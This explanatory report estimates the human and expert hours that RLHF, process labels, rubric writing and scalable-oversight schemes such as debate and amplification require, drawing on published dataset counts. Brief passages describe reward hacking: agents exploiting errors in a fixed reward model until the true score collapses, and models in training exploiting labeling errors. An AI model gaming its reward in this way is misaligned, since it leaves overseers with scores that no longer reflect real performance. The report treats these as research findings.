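# How many expert hours RLHF and scalable oversight require

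## What is being counted, and how judgments become hours

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. People judge a sample of the outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. Chatbot developers use RLHF because nobody can write a formula for what makes an answer helpful or a summary fair. Scalable oversight is a family of methods, most of them still experimental, that extend this approach by having AI systems help people judge work they could not judge well or cheaply alone.

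RLHF and scalable oversight both take human time. A contractor may need a few seconds to pick the better of two video clips, and a mathematician may need hours to check a proof. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) listed the amount of feedback first among the obstacles to training agents this way, and asked whether people could label enough data "within a realistic budget". The answer depends on how many judgments training needs, how long each takes and who is competent to make them.

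### The kinds of human judgment

A judgment, as the word is used here, is one decision by a person that serves as a training signal, whatever its form.

In a demonstration, a person writes an example answer and the model learns to imitate it. This works only where somebody can do the task. In a comparison, a person looks at two outputs and picks the better one. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, says it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. People can also compare behaviour they can't demonstrate. Few people could steer a simulated robot with many joints through a backflip, but anyone can see which of two attempts looks more like one.

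Researchers tend to collect comparisons of language model answers in groups. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI had contractors rank between four and nine answers to each prompt for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. Much of the information in these comparisons overlaps. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together as if they were separate data points, the model trained on them overfitted after a single pass, so they switched to treating all the pairs from one prompt as a unit.

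A process label is a judgment of one step in a model's reasoning rather than of its final answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) asked people to mark each step of a mathematical solution as positive (correct and reasonable), negative, or neutral (ambiguous, such as a technically valid but misleading move). They used labels only up to the first mistake. This kept the human effort close to that of judging the whole solution, because a person without an answer key has to look for the first mistake anyway. Later methods, which *LeanPRM* (2026) surveys, replace the human labelers with a program that samples many continuations from a given step and counts how many reach the right answer. This requires a final answer that a program can check.

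A rubric is a list of criteria that a person writes and a model applies. In the usual set-up, which *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalises, each prompt has its own weighted criteria, and a grading model decides yes or no on each. The reward is the weighted share of criteria on which the output did well, where doing well on a negative criterion means avoiding the fault. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for mentioning an interaction and −2 for false reassurance. An answer that names the drug, omits the interaction and gives no false reassurance earns (5 + 0 + 2)/10, or 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that checking an answer by program is the special case of a rubric with one criterion. Rubrics matter most where no such check exists, and the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*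 (2026) describes systems that train on expert-written criteria for that reason. The expert writes the criteria for a prompt once, perhaps slowly, and the grading model applies them to every output.

### The reward model

Similarly, a reward model is trained to predict human comparisons and can then score far more outputs than people could. Current practice descends from the version that Christiano, Leike and colleagues built in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their agents learned Atari games and simulated movement, which can take thousands of hours of play, too much for a person to watch and reward. While the agent acted, people compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and a neural network adjusted its scores to fit the comparisons collected so far. The agent's reward came from these scores.

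The fitting rule assumes that a difference in score translates into a probability of being preferred. For two clips A and B with total scores r(A) and r(B),

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

The gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins in the same way. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities match people's choices, allowing for people sometimes pressing the wrong button. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough.

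The leverage is sometimes smaller. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 training prompts, or roughly 130,000 to 300,000 outputs in all. The reward model then scored a similar number, 256,000, in a training run. Much of the saving in that project came from using the same reward model to train policies of three different sizes.

Reusing old judgments also has limits. According to Lambert, comparisons are most useful when the outputs come from the model in training or a closely related one, so a dataset becomes less useful as models change. An agent trained for a long time against a fixed reward model tends to find errors in that model. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which the reward model's score kept rising while the real game score collapsed. Fresh judgments correct this, so RLHF needs human work repeatedly.

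### Schemes for work that people cannot judge alone

Everything so far presumes a person who can recognise good work on sight. Three proposals from 2018 address the cases where nobody can.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to win debates against each other. Both models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a person judges which one gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, in which case the judge can follow one line of argument and ignore the rest of the enormous tree of possible arguments.

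*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, in which a person splits a question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the results. The model learns to produce the combined answer directly, which makes it better at helping the person with the next, harder question.

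Recursive reward modeling, from Leike and colleagues, uses models trained on easier evaluation tasks to help people judge models trained on harder ones. In their example, a model writes fantasy novels, and helper models summarise the plot, follow the characters and check the grammar so that a person can give feedback without reading the whole book each time.

Developers still plan to have models find each other's faults. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan to have copies of a model point out flaws in one another's outputs to a human judge. All three schemes need a person, though the debate and amplification papers both propose training a model to make most of that person's decisions. One can therefore count the human judgments the schemes require in the same way as those in ordinary RLHF.

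### From judgments to hours

The conversion used throughout is

H = N × t × m × (1 + o) / 60.

H is the number of human hours. N is the judgment budget, the total number of human judgments a training method needs; t is the number of minutes each judgment takes; m is the number of people who make each judgment; and o is the overhead for training and review, as a fraction of the judging time.

Judging 50,000 comparisons at 6 minutes each, with one person per comparison, would take 300,000 minutes, or 5,000 hours. Adding 20% overhead brings the total to 6,000 hours, which is three and a half years of one person's work at about 1,700 hours a year.

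Expert hours are the share of H that needs a person qualified to judge the task. This share must be measured in hours, because a share of judgments can be misleading. Suppose one in five of the 50,000 comparisons needs a specialist and takes 30 minutes, while the rest take 6. The specialists then make 20% of the judgments but work 56% of the hours.

The formula can be checked against the total time reported for the 2017 experiments. People answered 700 queries on the simulated robots. At the average of 3 to 5 seconds per query across the experiments, that gives 35 to 58 minutes. Christiano and colleagues reported that human time ranged from 30 minutes to 5 hours across all their tasks, with several hundred to several thousand comparisons per task.

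The number of people per judgment is often close to one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), one labeler usually judged each comparison, but 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool so that the researchers could measure agreement. More judges can help where single judgments are unreliable, but the hours grow in proportion to the number of judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and that weighted voting among several judges raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. Because the starting points differ, these figures do not show how much accuracy each extra judge adds.

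Overhead varies between projects, and the 20% in the example suits a large project that has already found its workers. Labelers for *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) often received detailed written feedback from a colleague and could reply to it. Finding good workers also takes time, because candidates must answer test questions that never enter the training data. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), these questions can easily outnumber the labels needed for a short training run, which would put o above 1, but they added only modestly to the longer runs.

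### Why a published count does not give hours

Developers who publish anything about their human data usually publish the size of a dataset, which at best gives N but not the time per judgment. If each of the 50,000 comparisons in the example took 5 seconds, the total would be under 70 hours before overhead instead of 5,000, but the published size would be the same.

Even N can be misleading, because the unit counted may not be the unit of work. InstructGPT's reward model trained on about ten times as many pairs as there were prompts, so multiplying the number of pairs by the time a ranking takes would overstate the hours about tenfold. Lightman and colleagues released 800,000 process labels covering 75,000 solutions, or about eleven per solution. Multiplying those labels by the time it takes to judge a step from scratch would also overstate the hours, because a person who has read the first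 four steps does not start over on the fifth.

Not every example in a dataset comes from a person. Lambert's *Training Overview* contrasts the InstructGPT recipe, which began with roughly 10,000 mainly human-written examples, with Tülu 3, a fully open recipe that began with about a million mainly synthetic ones. The Tülu 3 dataset was about a hundred times larger but may well have taken fewer human hours. The balance between human and AI preference data is unknown for the leading models, and as of 2026 no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

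The other gap is in qualifications. OpenAI screened its roughly 40 contractors for agreement with its researchers and for sensitivity to harmful content, but not for subject knowledge. Those criteria were reasonable for ranking everyday answers, but almost none of the contractors' hours would count as expert hours on a task that needs a chemist.

### Four ways in which the hours can grow

The required hours can grow through increases in N, t, m or the expert share. Each of these may rise with the difficulty of the task or, separately, with the capability of the model. Overhead can rise too, but much of it is fixed, so that part shrinks per judgment as a project gets larger.

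There are arguments for both a larger and a smaller N. A more complex task involves more details of what the user wants, so there is more to teach. But Leike and colleagues suggest that a model capable enough to act in the world may already have learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation, and then needs only a few judgments to connect them to the task. They also caution that a system that does not generalise as people do can solve a task in ways nobody thought to rule out, and more labels of the same kind may not fix that.

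Some kinds of difficulty increase the time per judgment, since reading a novel takes longer than watching a two-second clip. Shah and colleagues also expect supervision to become harder as the capability gap between model and overseer widens. Scalable oversight is an attempt to keep the time per judgment down despite these difficulties by giving overseers assistance.

The number of people needed per judgment depends on how reliable one person's judgment is. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time on mostly ordinary requests. If agreement is lower on harder material, or if better models make subtler mistakes, developers will need several opinions where one was once enough, or will have to accept noisier data and collect more of it.

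The expert share of the work seems to be rising. The people who trained the Atari agents worked from a description of one or two sentences. Lambert reports that human data work now concentrates on writing prompts and on tasks at the edge of what models can do, and that buyers must book labeling in mathematics and coding weeks ahead. However, a shortage of annotators doesn't show how many hours experts work.

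Expert hours are the product of these four quantities, so if N, t and m each double and the expert share goes from a quarter to a half, expert hours rise sixteenfold. A scheme can also save expert hours while increasing the number of judgments. For example, a debate that replaced one hour of a specialist's time with three ten-minute verdicts from lay judges would triple N, halve H and need no expert, provided the lay judges reached the right answer.

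## Counts that developers have published

Most public information about N, the judgment budget in the hours formula, comes from developers' reports on their own models. OpenAI published exact counts for its summarization model in 2020 and for InstructGPT in 2022. Meta published a round figure in *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of open chat models. The table lists these counts for training data and gives some indication of the time involved.

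| Year | Work | Human input to training | Who supplied it | Indication of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 64,832 comparisons | Labelers from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | "thousands of labeler hours" in total |
| 2022 | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 12,725 demonstrations | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | Half of the answers to contractors' own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer |
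| 2022 | The same report | 33,207 rankings of 4 to 9 outputs | The same contractors | A timer in one screenshot |
| 2023 | *Llama 2* | Over 1 million comparisons | A growing number of annotators | 14 weekly batches |

### What the early counts contain

The comparisons in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* accumulated over four generations of reward models. The paper's list of labels by source adds up to about 10,800 for the first generation, 41,900 for the second and nearly 65,000 for the last. The researchers had no systematic plan for which models to sample from, and they thought a simpler approach could probably reproduce their results. The task may therefore have needed fewer comparisons than this exploratory project used.

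Labelers spent no time writing example answers for the summarization model. It learned from about 123,000 Reddit posts and the short summaries that the posters had written for them. Those summaries were also used in the comparisons. In about 44% of the labels, one of the two texts was the original poster's summary and the other came from a model.

InstructGPT had to handle a much wider range of requests, so OpenAI paid people to write demonstrations. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, contractors wrote both the prompts and the answers for 11,295 of the 12,725 training examples, or 89%. The number of separate writing tasks was smaller than 11,295, because a contractor would often write one general instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers then made multiple data points from it by sampling different sets of examples.

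The answers were also short, and many of the about 13,000 demonstrations had answers of only a line or two. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The median answer was 18 tokens long for prompts the contractors wrote themselves and 39 for customers' prompts. The contractors' prompts, with their worked examples, had a median of 324 tokens, so most of the text in those demonstrations was in the prompts.

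The training count understates the human work that went into the rankings. Contractors ranked outputs for the 33,207 prompts in the training set and for another 17,887 that the researchers set aside to check the reward model. The prompts set aside made up 35% of all the rankings. A strict definition of N excludes them because the model never trained on them, but ranking their outputs took the same people's time.

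A third InstructGPT dataset contained 31,144 customer prompts for the reinforcement learning stage and had no human labels. The three training sets total about 77,000 examples, but 40% of them are these unlabeled prompts.

Headcounts can also mislead when a few workers produce most of the data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 of the crowdworkers on Anthropic's early chatbot project produced about 80% of the data. The researchers assessed these workers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, not by whether they picked the same responses as the researchers. The workers wrote their side of each conversation before choosing between two replies, so a comparison in this dataset includes some writing time, unlike a comparison of two ready-made summaries.

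Other projects bought both demonstrations and comparisons through a vendor. OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a model trained to answer questions using a web browser, credits the data company Surge AI with helping to collect data and individual contractors with providing demonstrations and comparisons.

Meta's annotators delivered comparisons in weekly batches, which tended to grow over time. *Llama 2* attributes the growth to Meta bringing in more annotators and to the annotators becoming more efficient as they got used to the task. Meanwhile, Meta deliberately collected more conversations with several turns, so the average sample got longer. Practice would have reduced the time per judgment and longer samples would have increased it, but the batch sizes do not show which effect was larger.

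Researchers condensed the early projects into a rule of thumb of 10,000 high-quality instructions and 100,000 preferences. An instruction here is a demonstration, meaning a prompt with a good answer. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, repeated the rule in 2024 but called the works behind it increasingly out of date and their scale antiquated. InstructGPT's 12,725 demonstrations fit the first number well. The second number is three times InstructGPT's count of rankings but well below its count of pairs, so the fit depends on which unit is used.

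### Turning the counts into hours

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives both a count and a rough total time. In ordinary usage "thousands" of hours means somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000. Rearranging the hours formula gives the labeler time behind each comparison:

t × m × (1 + o) = 60 × H / N.

Dividing 2,000 hours by 64,832 comparisons gives a low estimate of 1.9 minutes per comparison. The high estimate is 9.3 minutes. Both include any training and repeated judging counted in the total hours. For each comparison, a person read a Reddit post and chose between two summaries of fewer than 48 tokens each. The low estimate is more than twenty times the 3 to 5 seconds that people needed to compare two video clips in the 2017 experiments.

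The total covers labelers but not researchers, who also put in a significant amount of time. The researchers wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements with labelers on video calls. They also did some of the comparisons to check the labelers' work. The missing hours are the expert hours, because the project defined a good summary as one that the researchers judged to be good.

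On one set of comparisons, the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Hourly workers could therefore do nearly all of the judging in place of the researchers, but only with regular attention from them.

The time information for InstructGPT is much weaker. A screenshot of the labeling website in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* includes a timer at 5 minutes 39 seconds. If that were the typical time for a ranking, the training set would have taken

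33,207 × 5.65 / 60 ≈ 3,100 hours,

and the rankings set aside for checking would bring the total to about 4,800 hours. Divided among 40 contractors, that is 120 hours each, or three weeks of full-time work. The result is plausible, but one screenshot cannot establish an average and the timer may have covered only part of a task.

If each comparison took one minute, a million comparisons for Llama 2 would take 16,700 hours. At the summarization project's 1.9 to 9.3 minutes per comparison, they would take roughly 31,000 to 154,000 hours, or 18 to 90 years of one person's work. The true figure could be higher, because conversations with several turns probably take longer to read than a Reddit post and two short summaries. At the same rates, the 100,000 preferences in the rule of thumb would take about 3,100 to 15,400 hours.

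### The human share since 2022

By the time Llama 2 appeared, developers had begun to replace some of this work with AI output. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used human judgments to train models to be helpful, but replaced human judgments of harm with AI feedback, except in models trained for comparison. The method removed harm comparisons from the human count, although people could not recognise a harmful answer any faster than before.

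The newsletter Interconnects reported in 2024 that models had become better than people at writing demonstrations (example answers) for most tasks, and that developers were using model-written ones instead. It said preferences were the only human data left in the standard recipe. It quotes Thomas Scialom, who led alignment work on Meta's Llama 3, as saying he would spend "100%" of his alignment data budget on preferences. He argued that RLHF cost less than collecting more demonstrations and generally led to better performance.

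Interconnects, drawing on the reports on Llama 3.1, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and Apple's models, lists six rounds of preference training for Llama 3.1, five for Llama 2 and four for Nemotron. A round is one cycle of collecting or generating data and retraining the model. It can involve any number of judgments, so the number of rounds does not measure human effort. Llama 2's five rounds, for example, drew on 14 weekly batches of comparisons.

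Nvidia also ran several rounds for Nemotron without buying preferences on Meta's scale, using a large amount of synthetic data instead. According to Interconnects, people in the field largely did not consider the result as strong as Meta's. That could mean human preferences were worth their cost, but the comparison is weak evidence because the two companies' models differed in many other ways.

By 2026 the training recipe had changed again, and more human work was going into prompts and very hard tasks. The share of preference data that comes from humans is still unknown for the latest models. According to Lambert, the largest recent human preference datasets to accompany released models are HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference, from Nvidia's Nemotron team.

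Secrecy about methods only partly explains the missing numbers. According to Lambert, data vendors' standard contracts often prohibit buyers from releasing the data they have bought, and the clause may be in the fine print. Many smaller teams use AI feedback or somebody else's reward model, so they have no human comparisons of their own to count, although that reward model may have been trained on thousands of hours of human work.

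### Why the counts do not form a trend

The published comparison counts rise from 65,000 in 2020 to over a million in 2023, and few have been published since. For several reasons, these counts do not support the conclusion that better models needed more and more human judgment until AI took over the judging.

The size of a comparison dataset depends on whether rankings or pairs are counted. InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings contain between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many outputs each ranking covered. At ten pairs per ranking, the total is about 330,000, which would make the dataset five times as large as the earlier summarization dataset in pairs, although it is half the size in rankings.

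Comparisons also differ in how much of a task they cover. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, labelers mostly worked on summaries of passages or summaries of summaries. The researchers estimated that collecting data on whole books would cost over 50 times as much per data point, because labelers would have to read the entire book. A thousand comparisons could therefore require very different amounts of work, even within one project.

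If a person states a preference after every reply in a long chat, a developer can turn the chat into many training examples, which Lambert calls unrolling. Each preference is a real judgment, but the person reads the earlier turns only once. Multiplying the number of examples by the time needed to read a whole conversation would count that reading repeatedly.

Developers also disagree about which judgments to keep. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers have disclosed about their alignment data, notes that Anthropic's early chatbot project kept a comparison only if the worker expressed more than the weakest available preference. OpenAI's summarization researchers tested a similar filter and found that it made their reward model worse. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the others, but still helped.

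This choice matters more as models improve. The share of comparisons in which Meta's annotators were unsure or found one answer only negligibly better rose sharply over the 14 batches. *Llama 2* attributes the rise to improvements in the models, which meant that annotators increasingly had to choose between two equally good answers.

If a developer wants 100,000 comparisons after discarding every near-tie, annotators must make 125,000 judgments when near-ties are 20% of the data and 200,000 when they are 50%. The published count would be 100,000 in both cases, although the second dataset took 60% more judgments.

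OpenAI's agreement rates showed a similar pattern, from about 85% when the most proficient labelers made the easiest comparisons to about 65% when the least proficient ones compared two outputs from the same trained model. Using the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that the team usually preferred to label more comparisons once each. If a developer switches to three labelers because comparisons are close, m triples and N does not change.

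The rising share of near-ties at Meta shows that comparisons became harder to make, but not that the underlying tasks had become too difficult for the annotators. Two answers can be hard to rank because both are excellent, in which case choosing the wrong one does little damage. They can also look equally good because the judge cannot see a mistake in one of them, which is a different problem.

The term "human" also covers preferences that people gave without being paid. *Decoding Alignment* reports that Anthropic first trained its reward models on comparisons built from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, using the communities' votes as preferences. Users of chatbots and image generators also produce preferences when they click a thumbs-up or choose one of several pictures.

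Preference pairs can be made without any human choice. In mathematics, a developer can sample two answers, check them with a program and record the correct one as preferred. Apple describes its data as "both human annotated and synthetic", but doesn't specify whether people wrote prompts, wrote answers or picked between outputs. Each of these tasks takes a different amount of time and may require a different person.

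Developers often buy data they do not use. Lambert describes a typical contract in which batches arrive weekly for six weeks. The buyer spends the first weeks calibrating the instructions and expects to discard a larger share of those early batches because of poor quality. Lambert thinks developers probably waste millions of dollars on preference data that never reaches a final model. The final training set therefore contains fewer judgments than people made, though possibly more than the model needed.

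### What annotation reports leave out

Developers would solve many of these problems by reporting, for each dataset, how many judgments people made, how many people judged each item, what qualifications they had and how long they took. The best evidence on how often authors provide these details comes from academic research.

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 in the main venues for research on language processing. The papers contained 2,667 annotation tasks. The researchers used a language model to fill in a form with 26 categories for each paper, after testing it against 41 papers coded by hand.

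The papers reported the source of the annotators for 90.4% of the tasks, their expertise for 86.5% and the number of items for 86.0%. They provided usable guidelines for only 34.1% of the tasks, gave information about language proficiency for 24.0% and mentioned training for 18.7%.

The audit's 26 categories included the number of items, the number of annotators per item and the rate of pay, but not the time that annotators spent. The audit therefore cannot show how often papers omit labeling time, but it does show that even a detailed set of reporting standards can omit it.

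The form allowed the answer that a task required only general language skills, and that answer probably counted as reporting expertise. The share of tasks that came with a description of the annotators' qualifications may therefore be lower than the 86.5% reporting rate for expertise.

Reported numbers were sometimes hard to interpret. When two people independently coded the same task, they recorded the same total number of items only 49.3% of the time. They agreed on the annotators' expertise 52.1% of the time and on where the annotators came from 66.2%. The researchers started with 61 papers for this exercise and excluded 20, some because the coders could not settle how many annotation tasks a paper contained.

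Studies in which people evaluated model output reported less than studies that built datasets, and were more likely to omit how they recruited, trained and paid annotators. Reporting improved steadily up to 2021 but more slowly after 2022, when the field introduced a checklist for authors. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist produced a substantial immediate improvement.

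These rates may make the field's reporting look more complete than it is, because the researchers searched for papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human annotation, and such papers may describe it more fully. The rates also come from conference and journal papers, so they do not measure how often AI companies omit the same details from reports on their models.

The researchers reported that the two professors put in about 10 hours between them, and that the postdocs, doctoral students and master's students "each contributed approximately 50 hours overall". If that means 50 hours for each of the three groups, the total is 160 hours. That averages 2.2 hours for each of the 72 annotation tasks in the hand-coded papers, including pilot rounds and discussion. At least two people coded each task, so the average is at most about 67 minutes per person.

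The sentence could also mean that each of the ten researchers and students worked for 50 hours. The total would then be about 510 hours, or seven hours per task. The reported cost of about €6,300 fits the first reading better, since it comes to €39 an hour under that reading and €12 under the second.

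## Counts of process labels, rubrics and expert-written tasks

The comparisons counted so far are judgments of whole outputs, and labeling each step of an answer takes more judgments. A twelve-step solution takes one judgment if the labeler checks only the final answer and twelve if the labeler marks every step. If the labeler stops at the first mistake, a solution that goes wrong at step five takes five.

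The extra step labels are most useful on hard problems. Most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake, so marking the whole attempt "wrong" gives little information. Step labels also show where the reasoning failed.

### PRM800K

The main public collection of process labels is PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. They trained on roughly 800,000 of these labels, which covered 12,000 problems, with about eleven labels per solution and 67 per problem. The remaining quarter either served to check the labelers or belonged to tasks that a labeler could not complete.

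For the first 5% of the training labels, labelers judged several possible continuations at each step. Many of the continuations were repetitive, and the labelers spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. The researchers then had them label complete solutions instead, in ten rounds. In each round, a model wrote many solutions per problem, a program checked the final answers, and the labelers received the wrong solutions that the current reward model had scored highest. The reward model had missed at least one mistake in each of these solutions, so the labels were likely to correct the reward model.

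In a simulation where a large reward model replaced the labelers, this kind of selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random sampling. At that ratio, matching PRM800K with randomly chosen solutions would have taken about two million labels.

Each second spent per label would add about 300 hours to the full collection, so the work would have taken about 3,000 hours at 10 seconds a label and about 9,000 at 30 seconds. It is also unclear how many of these were expert hours. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes the labelers as domain experts. Lightman and colleagues describe a screening test in which candidates had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 questions.

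The process labels produced a better reward model than final answers did. The researchers had the model choose the best of many solutions to each problem, and it chose correctly for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent mathematics, physics and chemistry exams, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. The final-answer model had about ten times as much training data but learned from randomly sampled solutions, so the gap could reflect the choice of solutions as well as the type of label. In a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both types of label, process labels did better at every dataset size.

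A program could check final answers, so labelling them needed no people. Using process labels instead took over a million human judgments and improved results on the examination questions by nine percentage points.

### Step labels without people

Researchers soon looked for cheaper step labels. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* called human labeling difficult to scale and proposed automating it. The usual method uses computing time to sample several continuations from each step and check how many reach the right answer. If six of eight continuations from step three reach it but only one of eight from step four does, step four probably contains the mistake.

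People still check samples of the automatic labels. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies the method to models that write software tests. The researchers inspected 450 step labels and corrected 46 (about 10%). Because they were reviewing existing labels, they may have been more lenient than people labeling from scratch.

Other projects have a language model label the steps directly. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains models to answer questions by searching documents. Its research team judged 50 attempts by hand and agreed with 84% of the labeling model's step labels. Such an audit takes at most a few hundred judgments and need not grow with the training set.

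*VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model in training can exploit the remaining errors. In work such as browsing the web or operating software, even a person may not be able to tell whether a single action was right. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers then have to estimate an action's value from the final outcome. Its method avoids step labels by using a program to check each step against formal rules.

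Developers also returned to judging final answers, this time using programs to check them. The RLHF Book, Lambert's textbook, calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and dates the name to the work on Tülu 3 in late 2024. People don't have to judge any of the attempts, but somebody has to write the problem and the program that checks the answer.

### From judging outputs to writing tasks

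Writing problems and checks has since become an industry. A newsletter article by Barber and Denain for the research organisation Epoch AI draws on interviews with 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build training tasks. Each task consists of a prompt and a grader, which can be a program or a language model applying a rubric. The first tasks were in mathematics and coding, but demand is now growing for tasks that involve office work, such as filing reports or building spreadsheets, in simulated software that the industry calls environments.

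The largest figure for hours comes from a vendor, Mercor. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in Sequoia Capital's talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* that the company's network had supplied 2.5 million expert hours in a single quarter. At 1,700 hours per person per year, that rate equals the work of about 5,900 full-time people. The total covers many customers and does not separate training data from evaluations, so it does not show how many hours went into any one model.

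Foody also said that some leading developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At ten hours of human time per task, a figure he used in a pricing example, one such customer would use 1.5 million hours a quarter. The two claims are roughly consistent, but both come from a company that sells the work.

A rubric takes much longer to write than its length suggests. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the data company Surge AI produces them. An expert writes the prompt and a reference answer. The rubric's author reads several models' answers and restates what the user wants before drafting criteria. For each criterion, the author grades a reference answer by hand and checks that the grading model agrees, then edits the answer so that the grade should change and checks that it does.

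One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grading model counted the words "his heart" as a violation. The expert who wrote the criterion had to specify that alliteration meant the repetition of stressed initial consonants. A second expert reviews each prompt and rubric, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements.

### Published counts and hours

The most detailed figures come from evaluations, which developers use to measure models rather than train them. But most demand is for training. An employee of one start-up told Barber and Denain that the company received 10 to 20 times as many requests for training environments as for evaluations.

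*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a test of AI systems that write research reports. The work took over 2,800 hours for 101 prompts, or about 28 hours per prompt and 65 minutes per criterion. Each prompt had one author and two reviewers. The total may include some of the grading that people did to test the rubrics. In the paper, "expert" means someone with a strong background in science or engineering who is skilled at designing tasks. The participants chose topics they knew but were not specialists in each prompt's subject, so not all of the 2,800 hours are expert hours in the sense used in this report.

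PaperBench is OpenAI's test of whether AI systems can reproduce machine learning research. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports that an author of each original paper helped to write its rubric, and that a rubric took multiple weeks from first reading to final approval. This is elapsed time, so it does not convert directly into hours. If each rubric took one person two full working weeks, or 80 hours, the 20 rubrics would have taken 1,600 hours. Each rubric is a tree in which broad requirements branch into gradable criteria. The trees range from 94 to 2,551 entries, counting both requirements and criteria, so an average would describe few of them well.

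*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI evaluation, covers professional work such as legal and financial documents. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each task went through an average of five human reviews, or about 6,600 in total. The often-cited average of seven hours is the time a professional needs to do a task, which may differ from the time needed to write it.

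Model assistance can reduce the human time per criterion. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes DeepResearch Bench II, whose criteria were extracted automatically from expert-written articles and then revised by people. Experts spent over 400 hours reviewing 9,430 criteria, or about 2.5 minutes each. That is one twenty-fifth of the time per criterion in ResearchRubrics, but the 400 hours may exclude some of the manual revision and all the time spent writing the original articles.

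Some training sets have published counts but no published hours. Surge AI's training set has 1,000 prompts with a median of 19 criteria each. It would have taken about 20,000 hours at ResearchRubrics' rate of 65 minutes per criterion, but the true figure may be much lower because Surge AI's prompts do not call for long research reports. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a training experiment with 402 prompts from AdvancedIF, another expert-written set. Six colleagues of the researchers, three specialists in travel planning and three in research and academic writing, wrote the rubrics for *ARISE-RL* (2026).

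| Dataset | Reported by | Use | Size | Human time stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | Mehta and colleagues | Evaluation | 5,000 conversations, 48,562 criteria by physicians | – |
| PaperBench | Starace and colleagues | Evaluation | 20 papers, 8,316 criteria | Multiple weeks per paper |
| ResearchRubrics | Sharma and colleagues | Evaluation | 101 prompts, 2,593 criteria | Over 2,800 hours |
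| GDPval | Patwardhan and colleagues | Evaluation | 1,320 tasks | 7 hours to do a task |
| DeepResearch Bench II | *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* | Evaluation | 9,430 criteria | Over 400 hours of expert review |
| ComplexConstraints training set | Mehta and colleagues | Training | 1,000 prompts, median of 19 criteria | – |
| Part of AdvancedIF (instruction following) | *Autorubric* | Training and validation | 402 prompts, average of 7.44 criteria | – |
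| APEX Agents (professional work) | Sequoia Capital | Training | 1,800 tasks | – |

### Whether models can write the rubrics

If models could write good rubrics unaided, most of these hours would be unnecessary. Some projects already use model-written rubrics. *EvoRS* (2026) trained models on 944 creative and professional writing requests and 5,000 roleplay requests, using rubrics that a model proposed and revised over several rounds. *FinResearchBench II* (2026), an evaluation of financial reports, filtered a large pool of model-generated criteria and used people only to check the automated grading on a sample.

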